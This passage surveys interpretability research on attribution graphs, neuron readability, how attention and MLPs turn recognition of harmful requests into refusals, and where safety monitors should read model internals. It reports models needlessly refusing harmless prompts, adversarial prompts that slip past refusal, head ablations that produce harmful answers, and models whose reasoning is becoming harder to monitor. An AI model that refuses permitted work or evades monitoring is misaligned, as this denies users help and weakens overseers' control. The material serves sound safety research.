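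Real graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand, such as three features for the word "digital", because none of the automated methods Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough.

### What the graphs reveal about MLPs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features instead, its output changed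 to "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate features affect the answer.

The graphs for addition give a more exact picture of transformation. One layer of features can't go straight from two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature, one that responds to every pair that adds up to 5 and only those pairs. The feature's input would be a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs were both above the threshold, at least one of the other two would be as well, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

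Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has an intermediate step that avoids this problem. Some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they feed features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. This agrees with the many rough rules Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and also shows how the rules feed one another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which has no such simple explanation.

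These examples are a favorable selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How far the substitute can mislead

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the model's own. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on other features with those predicted from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also compared how disturbances spread through the original model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy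 than long ones.

Using a cross-layer transcoder changes how many steps a computation appears to take. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps made up only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but hides how layers reinforce one another. Counting the steps in a graph wouldn't measure how much of the model's work is transformation, because the count depends on the type of transcoder.

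The error terms are a more obvious gap, because they influence later features but the graph doesn't explain where they come from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. When each layer had its own transcoder, the tokens' share was 37%.

These errors can be largest on the prompts that matter most for safety. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active where its reply began. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training.

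The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behavior. In Haiku, features for known people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off, which researchers found only by comparing pairs of prompts.

### When the missing step is where to look

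Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, giving 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. In the graph, features at the end of the correct option lead to the letter "B" in the answer. This shows that heads carried information from option B to the end of the prompt. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year.

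The usual follow-up experiments don't fill this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed when they suppressed or strengthened features. A feature that works only by directing a head's attention would appear to do nothing in these tests. One prompt asked for the acronym of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" had little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect this is because it mainly affected where heads attended.

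Kamath and colleagues extended the method to explain attention scores. The score for position i reading from position j is xᵢᵀQₕxⱼ. If features make up both vectors, with xᵢ = Σₛ aₛvₛ and xⱼ = Σₜ bₜvₜ, the score becomes

score = Σₛ Σₜ aₛbₜ(vₛᵀQₕvₜ)

plus terms for offsets and errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. Suppose that the end of the prompt has a "multiple-choice question" feature with activation 2, and that the token "1945" has a "correct answer" feature with activation 3. If the head's query-key map links them with a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. After the softmax, this makes the attention on "1945" about 20 times as large relative to the other positions.

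Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To avoid this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only one layer at a time. The connections that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so this method explains attention better but MLPs less reliably.

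### Comparisons inside attention heads

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options. They supported this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option. However, they couldn't work out how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

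They also traced an ordinary case of induction, in which Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". The heads that carry the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' inputs, the model output generic aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

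The most informative case for the division between routing and transformation is a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and writes a signal that the property is plausible. Another set attends when they don't fit, and writes a signal that the statement is discordant. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' query-key calculation alone changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

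No fixed linear map could make this comparison in general, just as none could find the repeated name in GPT-2, because adding one number for the object to one for the color can't separate yellow bananas and red strawberries from red bananas and yellow strawberries. The heads therefore transform information here, through their query-key maps. A graph with frozen patterns showed mostly generic noun features leading to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other, and nothing in it explained the difference.

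The same heads also seem to check whether sums are correct. For 18 + 5 = 23, they appeared to use the fact that 23 belongs to sequences that go up in fives. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model had first calculated the answer.

Explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method calculates these negative effects, but researchers have to look for the important ones by hand.

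*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by dividing the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. It then attributes the score to those parts rather than to individual pairs of features. Another option is to replace attention as well as the MLPs. An April 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, whose features combine the attention patterns of existing heads. Kamath and colleagues decided against using them for the time being because the transcoders' errors built up from layer to layer.

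Researchers outside Anthropic can also apply the original method, using a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain whole models by decomposing them into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes the change mainly to the need for tools that help with current safety problems.

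### Reading the neurons themselves

All these methods rely on the 2023 argument that neurons are too tangled to read directly. Cammarata rejected that argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped develop the original case for superposition in image models, but now argues that this case rested on a misreading and that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second network to stand in for them.

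Cammarata's main evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how different two jobs must be to be considered separate. Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis and also proposes that many apparent mixtures have an understandable history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

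*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. A second model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. These results are better evidence than a plausible label because the descriptions had to predict what the neuron does.

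A month after Cammarata's essay, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic program, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they read the added vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

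A neuron can pass this test and still respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when the text is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its output is easy to read, but its activity alone doesn't reveal which subject the text is about. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore stronger evidence that we can read what an MLP contributes than that we can read what it has detected. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent related concepts.

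Readable neurons can still be too numerous to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even in the favorable case that Tigges and colleagues studied, the model kept 320 expert neurons in every layer, while the transcoder for Haiku had about 235 active features per token across all layers. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a transcoder gives researchers a much shorter list to follow in exchange for its errors.

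Ameisen and colleagues had also compared neurons with transcoder features in their 18-layer model, and the features scored well above the neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Cammarata argues that neurons do poorly in such comparisons because older tools were too weak to reveal what they do. The two sides have not yet tested the same large model with the same tools, so we don't know whether neurons or features explain a model better for a given amount of effort.

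Ameisen and colleagues point out that if neurons are readable enough, researchers could build attribution graphs from them with the same steps. These graphs would not need error terms to make up for an imperfect substitute. In the banana example, such a graph might include neurons that respond to a false statement, but it would not explain how the heads compared the color with the fruit unless it also attributed their attention scores.

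## How recognizing a harmful request becomes a refusal

Researchers using circuit tracing found refusal features active at the start of one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies but couldn't trace what had activated them. A refusal takes at least two steps. The model has to recognize that a request is harmful, and that recognition has to change what it writes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) argues that attention mainly supplies the first step and MLPs the second. Its experiments are good evidence that safety training mostly strengthens the second step. The evidence that attention and MLPs divide the steps this way is weaker, because attention scores higher on one kind of measurement and MLPs on another.

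### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that recognizing harm and refusing can each occur without the other. They compared the model's activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, the activations for harmful instructions that the model went on to accept still resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the second, they resembled those for instructions that the model accepts. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

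Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the first position. Adding either this direction or a refusal direction to a harmless instruction made the model refuse it. To distinguish the two directions, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually didn't.

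"No" here could mean that the model judges the prompt harmless, or it could appear because the refusal direction promotes negative words. In the comments on a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words rather than making the model decline in any deeper sense. The same question arises for any measure of refusal that relies on words, including the one Weng and colleagues use.

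### Measuring recognition and refusal writing

Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless request of similar structure. In the post-trained models, they took measurements at the position just before the first word of the answer.

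Here, x is the residual stream entering a layer, a is the attention update and m is the MLP update. The first measure is the AUC of a linear probe that classifies requests as harmful or harmless using only a or only m. Weng and colleagues trained each probe on 70 pairs of requests and tested it on the other 30.

An update can contain information that the residual stream already held. The second measure therefore compares probes on the residual stream before and after each update:

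attention's gain = AUC[x + a] − AUC[x]

MLP's gain = AUC[x + a + m] − AUC[x + a]

The third measure, the refusal evidence score, applies the logit lens and compares two lists of words. R contains eight words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "I". C contains eight words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". If zᵥ is the logit of word v, then

RES(x) = log Σᵣ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ꜀ exp(z꜀)

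where r runs over R and c over C. This is the logarithm of how much more probable the refusal words are, taken together, than the compliance words. The refusal writing score is the change in RES when a component adds its update:

attention's score = RES(x + a) − RES(x)

MLP's score = RES(x + a + m) − RES(x + a)

Finally, Weng and colleagues subtract the average score on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Suppose each list had one word, and that on a harmful request an MLP raises the logit of "Sorry" from 1 to 3.5 and lowers the logit of "Sure" from 3 to 2.5. RES rises from −2 to 1, so the MLP's score is 3. If the same MLP scores 0.5 on the matched harmless request, its harm-selective refusal writing is 2.5. They add up these differences over all layers to get the net refusal writing of attention or of the MLPs.

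### What post-training changes

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, averaged over layers. The difference was largest in early layers. In those layers, attention updates also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while MLP updates had no effect or made them slightly harder to separate.

Post-training didn't systematically improve recognition of harmful requests. Probes on the base models did about as well, even though these models had not been trained to refuse. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how it represented their harmfulness.

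Post-training changed writing toward refusal much more. The MLPs' net writing toward refusal rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in only 12. In every post-trained model, the MLPs' net total was higher than attention's. The MLPs' writing also cancelled out less across layers. For each unit they wrote toward refusal, they wrote 0.78 units against it before post-training and 0.32 after. For attention, the figure fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so it still wrote slightly more against refusal than toward it.

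Larger updates alone don't explain this. Weng and colleagues also computed the scores with 16 pairs of randomly chosen word lists. During post-training, the MLPs' positive refusal writing rose from 1.10 to 4.20 times the median for the random lists, and attention's rose from 0.77 to 1.63 times.

After post-training, more of the writing also happened near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in the post-trained models, up from 23% in the base models, where an even spread would give 25%.

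However, the two kinds of model received different inputs. The post-trained models received the request in their chat format, ending where the answer would begin. The base models received only the request, and Weng and colleagues measured at its last token, where "Sorry" would be an odd next word anyway. In a control with six pairs, both models received the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:".

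| Model pair | MLPs' net refusal writing, before → after | Last quarter's share, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Refusal writing still increased in every pair, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 9B. The share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two pairs. The shift toward late layers therefore seems to depend on the chat format or on where the measurement is taken, and isn't a general effect of post-training on the weights.

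### At the start of the answer

Six of the Qwen models can reason in text before they answer. Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, MLP refusal writing just before the answer was 13.9, while attention's was −1.5.

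This doesn't show that the outcome is undecided until the answer begins. In the middle of a reasoning passage, neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next word, even if the reasoning has already made a refusal inevitable. Weng and colleagues repeated the test in two models with three other word lists and found the same jump. But two of those lists came from the first eight tokens of the models' answers, and the third came from the usual openings of refusals, so their words are also more likely at the start of an answer.

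*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives direct evidence that the reasoning text can determine whether a model refuses before the first word of its answer. For some prompts, the same model refused after some reasoning passages and complied after others, but the outcome hardly varied among answers that followed the same passage.

The first word can also reflect the format of the response more than whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on a reasoning model at the start of its reasoning. Words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top of the predictions in the last layers whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer.

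A probe for refusal gives a different timeline from the word lists. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained one on the last layer's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's predicted chance of refusal was high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small set of attention heads in the deeper layers. Removing some of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

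The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmfulness. This would explain why its score was high during the reasoning, where Weng and colleagues could also detect harmfulness. Better-aligned models, including a Qwen3 reasoning model, showed little or no drop, which makes the two timelines easier to reconcile. But the removal experiment changed the models' answers, so attention heads can also stop a model that recognizes a harmful request from refusing it.

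### When recognition and refusal disagree

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, a model can fail at either. Weng and colleagues gave each prompt two scores. The perception score P is the average of the harmfulness probes' standardized outputs over selected attention layers. The decision score D is the average of refusal writing over selected MLP layers. In the three models they plotted, ordinary requests scored low on both, and harmful requests that the model refused scored high on both.

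Some groups of adversarial prompts, which try to get a harmful answer past a model's safety training, scored low on both. Others scored higher on P but still low on D, as one would expect if the model recognized the harm and recognition had little effect on its answer. A monitor that read only refusal writing couldn't distinguish these cases. (Weng and colleagues use the two scores in a monitor they call Sentinel.)

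Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused scored higher on P than the harmless requests they answered, but lower than typical harmful requests in the main comparison. Partial recognition may therefore contribute to unnecessary refusals. Zhao and colleagues placed such requests closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one, which is compatible with an intermediate score.

### Patching attention and restoring MLPs

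The scores describe each component's output but don't show that the MLPs act on what attention brings. To test this, Weng and colleagues patched attention and then stopped selected later MLPs from responding:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and on its harmless match, and save the updates at the position just before the answer.
2. Run one of the requests again, but give a few attention layers their updates from the other request. Let everything after them recompute, and record the final refusal evidence.
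3. Repeat step 2, but also reset a few later MLPs to their updates from the request's original run.

If S, S_A and S_AM are the final refusal evidence in the original run, after the patch, and after the patch with the MLPs reset, then

blocked share = (S_A − S_AM) / (S_A − S)

For example, if the patch raises the evidence from −6 to −2 and resetting the MLPs brings it back to −5, the reset blocked 3 of the 4 points, or 75%. The table gives the results with reasoning switched off. The last column comes from a control that reset the same number of MLPs, chosen at random from the layers after the patch.

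| Model | Attention updates inserted | Chosen MLPs reset | Random MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Harmful into harmless | 19% | Not tested |
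| Qwen3.5 9B | Harmless into harmful | 11% | Not tested |

In Llama, inserting harmless updates into harmful requests had no clear effect, so there was nothing to block.

The patch also changed how often Gemma and Qwen3 8B refused. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the patch and 16 once the MLPs were restored to their original values. For Qwen3 8B, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. Qwen3.5 9B refused 29 requests both before and after the patch, so its low blocked shares concern an effect too small to change its answers. With reasoning switched on, the patch changed the number of refusals by at most two in each of the three models tested, possibly because the reasoning text had already determined the answer.

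In Gemma, random MLPs blocked almost as much of the effect as the chosen ones. This supports the general claim that the effect passes through later MLPs, but not that a particular group of them turns recognition into refusal. The random and chosen sets also overlapped in two models. Three of Llama's five random layers and one of Gemma's four were also chosen layers.

Only Qwen3 8B had no overlap between the chosen and random MLPs, so its result is the most informative. The chosen MLPs were in layers 21 to 23 of 36, counting from 0, and the random ones were in layers 32, 33 and 35. These later MLPs blocked less than half as much as the chosen ones, although late layers do most of the writing according to the word lists. This must be partly because resetting an earlier MLP also protects everything after it from the change. Still, none of the chosen MLPs in Llama, Qwen3 8B or Gemma was in the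 last quarter of its network, so this experiment provides little evidence about the layers where refusal writing is strongest.

Weng and colleagues also compared resetting MLPs with resetting attention in the same later layers, using 50 pairs of requests they had not used to choose the layers. Resetting MLPs blocked 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3 8B and 83% in Gemma. Resetting attention blocked −15%, −35% and 19%, respectively. A negative value means that later attention counteracted the patch, a form of self-repair.

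This control somewhat favors MLPs because the patch changes the residual stream at only one position. Later MLPs at that position receive the whole changed vector, while later attention heads still read mostly from earlier, unchanged positions. The heads can respond by attending elsewhere or by reading the changed position, but they have fewer ways to pass the change on. Llama's figure was also well below the 64% in the main experiment, which used different layers, so how much MLPs carry depends on which MLPs the researchers reset.

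### Two yardsticks

Weng and colleagues apply each measure to both attention and MLPs, but they use different measures to assign their roles. They credit attention with recognizing harmful requests because of its probe scores, and MLPs with producing refusals because of their effect on output words. Neither result is enough to show which component does the underlying computation.

Attention was almost certain to contribute more than MLPs to recognition in the post-trained models, because the position before the answer holds a formatting token that is the same for every request. Before any attention layer has acted, a probe there can score no better than 0.5, as at position B in the toy model. All information about the request has to arrive through attention, so attention passes the position test for routing. But MLPs at the positions of the request's words may have already computed that the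 request was harmful, just as early MLPs process the subject of a fact before attention moves the result. Measurements at the last position can't rule this out.

A probe can reach a high AUC even if the model has no concept of harm. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report on the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace measured AUCs of about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When they had the test prompts rewritten in different words, the early AUCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the probes had relied largely on vocabulary. Weng and colleagues' matched requests reduce differences in sentence structure, but the harmful requests still contain different words from the harmless ones.

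The refusal writing score has the opposite bias, toward late layers. Like direct logit attribution, it credits the component that turns a signal into output words rather than the one that computed the signal. Across three models and four sets of word lists, the MLP with the largest positive score was in the last layer in 11 of the 12 cases.

The choice of words matters as well. Each refusal writing score is the difference between two successive readings, so the scores for attention and MLPs add up to the total change across the network. This makes it possible to calculate attention's share. In Qwen3 8B, it varies greatly:

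| Word lists | Attention | MLPs | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lists | −1.94 | 16.73 | −13% |
| "I" as the only refusal word | 0.47 | 15.39 | 3% |
| Three words each, from the model's own answers | −0.52 | 15.40 | −3% |
| Eight words each, from the model's own answers | 7.73 | 7.16 | 52% |

The total hardly changes between the first row and the last, but attention's share rises from a negative value to about half. The longest refusal list drawn from the model's answers includes "illegal", "request" and "instructions", which could describe the prompt as easily as begin a refusal. MLPs wrote more than attention in the other 11 cases, so the main result is fairly robust, but a percentage from any one list would mean little.

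A high refusal writing score isn't evidence of transformation in the strict sense either, because a fixed matrix that turned a harmfulness direction into a higher logit for "Sorry" would also score well. A better test would be to replace these MLPs with linear surrogates and check whether the model still refuses, but Weng and colleagues didn't try this.

### Detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

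One can avoid word lists by measuring refusal along a direction in the model's own activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already found attention heads that write to such a direction. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, applied the same approach to both heads and MLP neurons in six models. (This is Tsui-Wei Weng, not the Weng who led the study of the 18 pairs.) They used pairs of prompts that differ in a word that makes one of them harmful, such as "bomb" instead of "model", and defined three kinds of component:

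- Harm-detection heads attend more from the last token to the changed word when that word is harmful. A head's score is the average difference in attention weight between the two prompts.
- Refusal heads write along the refusal direction during the reply.
- Safety neurons are MLP neurons that write along the same direction.

To find the refusal direction in layer l, Chu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the average for helpful replies from the average for refusals:

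dₗ = mean(xₗ during refusals) − mean(xₗ during helpful replies)

A head or neuron with average output o during refusals then scores o·dₗ. On this measure, attention supplies some of the refusal signal directly, so its role isn't limited to recognizing harmful requests. Detection heads are defined using attention weights, which MLPs don't have, so the definition would miss an MLP that recognizes the word "bomb" as dangerous at the word's own position.

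Zeroing the top harm-detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' output, and zeroing the top safety neurons reduced it even more. Removing equal numbers of random components had little effect. Chu and colleagues then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral prompts. In five models, using the neutral prompt's outputs in the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads in most of these models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that influence passes through safety neurons.

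All three kinds of component affect the models' answers. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads or refusal heads, or multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. On one set of adversarial prompts, the average share of safe answers rose from 42% to 66% with stronger detection heads, 64% with stronger refusal heads and 72% with stronger safety neurons. The three can't be ranked from these results because the multipliers and numbers of components differed. Combining the changes worked better in most cases, but five of the six edited models also refused more harmless prompts.

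The refusal direction comes from replies already in progress, so some components that align with it may keep a refusal going without having helped to start it.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the component that starts this process. In Qwen3 8B, the best candidate was a head in layer 17 that attends to the sensitive word. It supplied less than 1% of the direct logit attribution toward refusal, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads on that measure, but removing it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested.

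This head has little effect by itself, though. Swapping its output between prompts changed Frank's measure of the model's response by only about 1%. In Phi-4-mini, removing the corresponding head left all 30 refusals in place, while intervening on 26 heads reduced them to 18.

Frank also credits MLPs with only about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3 8B. Their share is 113% in Weng and colleagues' figures for the same model, using their main word lists. Frank used different prompts, including politically sensitive ones, and compared refusal with a matched answer to each prompt. The gap is another reason not to treat either figure as the MLPs' share of refusal.

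### Copying weights from a safer model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested refusal without probes or word lists. They copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts that the first model had refused and the second had answered. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model refused 61 of the prompts with the copied MLP weights and 8 with the copied attention weights. MLP weights also restored more refusals than attention weights did in a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B.

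This is the best evidence that safety training changes behavior mainly through MLPs. The comparison is uneven, though, because MLPs hold most of the parameters in each layer. The MLP weights also caused the model to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Finding where training stored a change also doesn't show how the model computes its answer.

The most effective MLPs were in the middle of the network. Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches for the best combination. On their own, these layers restored 13 refusals out of 100 in the Qwen-based model, while the last four layers restored 7. The evidence from the Llama pair is weak, because no single block restored more than 2 refusals out of 30.

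Middle MLPs may help turn recognition into an internal refusal signal, which late MLPs then turn into words. This would fit both these results and Weng and colleagues' finding that refusal is written late. The MLPs that blocked the effect of patched attention were also closer to the middle than to the end. None of these studies traced the signal from the middle MLPs to the late ones, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

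Attention matters even in the weight-copying experiment. The safety-trained model refused all 100 prompts, while the two partial copies together refused at most 69 of them. At least 31 refusals therefore required the new attention and MLP weights together, or changes elsewhere in the model.

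## Where a safety monitor should read

If attention brings the evidence that a request is harmful and MLPs turn it into a refusal, a monitor could read the output of either, or the residual stream that both write to. The choice matters more now that a model's visible reasoning is a less complete guide to what it is doing, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

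### Four places to read

A monitor can read attention outputs, MLP updates (or the neurons and features behind them), the residual stream, or several of these at once. Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, a paper about a monitor that reads attention heads, list the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. At a single token position, this model offers a monitor the following:

| What the monitor reads | Vectors | Numbers in each | Total |
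|---|---|---|---|
| All head outputs | 1,024 | 128 | 131,072 |
| All MLP updates | 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| All MLP neurons | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Residual stream after every layer | 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Residual stream after one layer | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

A head's output here means the 128 numbers it gathers from the positions it attends to, before the model converts them into an update.

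Head outputs show what information has just reached a position, and a few of them may carry a clear signal. MLP updates can contain conclusions that weren't in any of the inputs. The residual stream is the simplest choice, since one vector holds everything that earlier components have written and not erased, and the monitor's designer doesn't have to know where the signal came from. Reading several places at once preserves the differences between them, for example when a model detects harm but doesn't move toward refusing. However, the monitor then has more numbers to read and needs more training data.

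Attention patterns alone are a poor substitute for head outputs because they show where a head reads but not what information it moves. In the toy model from the first section, the head puts a weight of 0.9 on position A whether or not A's feature is present. A monitor given only this weight would have an AUC of 0.5 for A's feature, while one given the head's output would detect it every time. Patterns do sometimes change in response to danger, as in the harm-detection heads that Chu and colleagues found, but even then they leave out the content.

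### The argument for watching movers

The argument for reading attention has three premises:

1. A model acts at particular positions. The first word of its reply, for example, comes from the last position of the prompt.
2. The evidence that something is wrong usually lies at earlier positions, such as the user's request.
3. Only attention carries information from one position to another.

So the evidence has to pass through attention heads before the model can act on it, and a monitor can catch it there.

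The premises are well supported. They apply even to problems that develop during a reply, because each new position starts with little more than its own token and can receive other information about the earlier text only through attention.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a dataset called AI Liar, in which the honest and deceptive versions of an example contain an identical question and answer. Only the system prompt, which describes the situation, makes one of the answers a lie. A probe that reads the answer's tokens can tell the two versions apart only because attention has moved information there from the system prompt.

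However, attention may deliver the information needed for a conclusion without the conclusion itself. Suppose heads bring two features to a position, and the situation is dangerous only if exactly one of them is present. The head outputs contain all the information, but a linear probe can't detect this exclusive or. The monitor would need its own nonlinear step to compute what the model's MLP is about to compute.

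The argument also doesn't establish which head to watch. Other heads can take over when one fails, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2, so the same kind of evidence may not always come through the same head.

### The argument for watching transforming components

The opposing argument starts from the observation that danger often lies in a combination, such as the toy model's request for instructions that also mentions explosives. MLPs perform many of the nonlinear steps that detect combinations. If the model's behavior then depends on the detected combination rather than its separate parts, the monitor should read the components that detect it.

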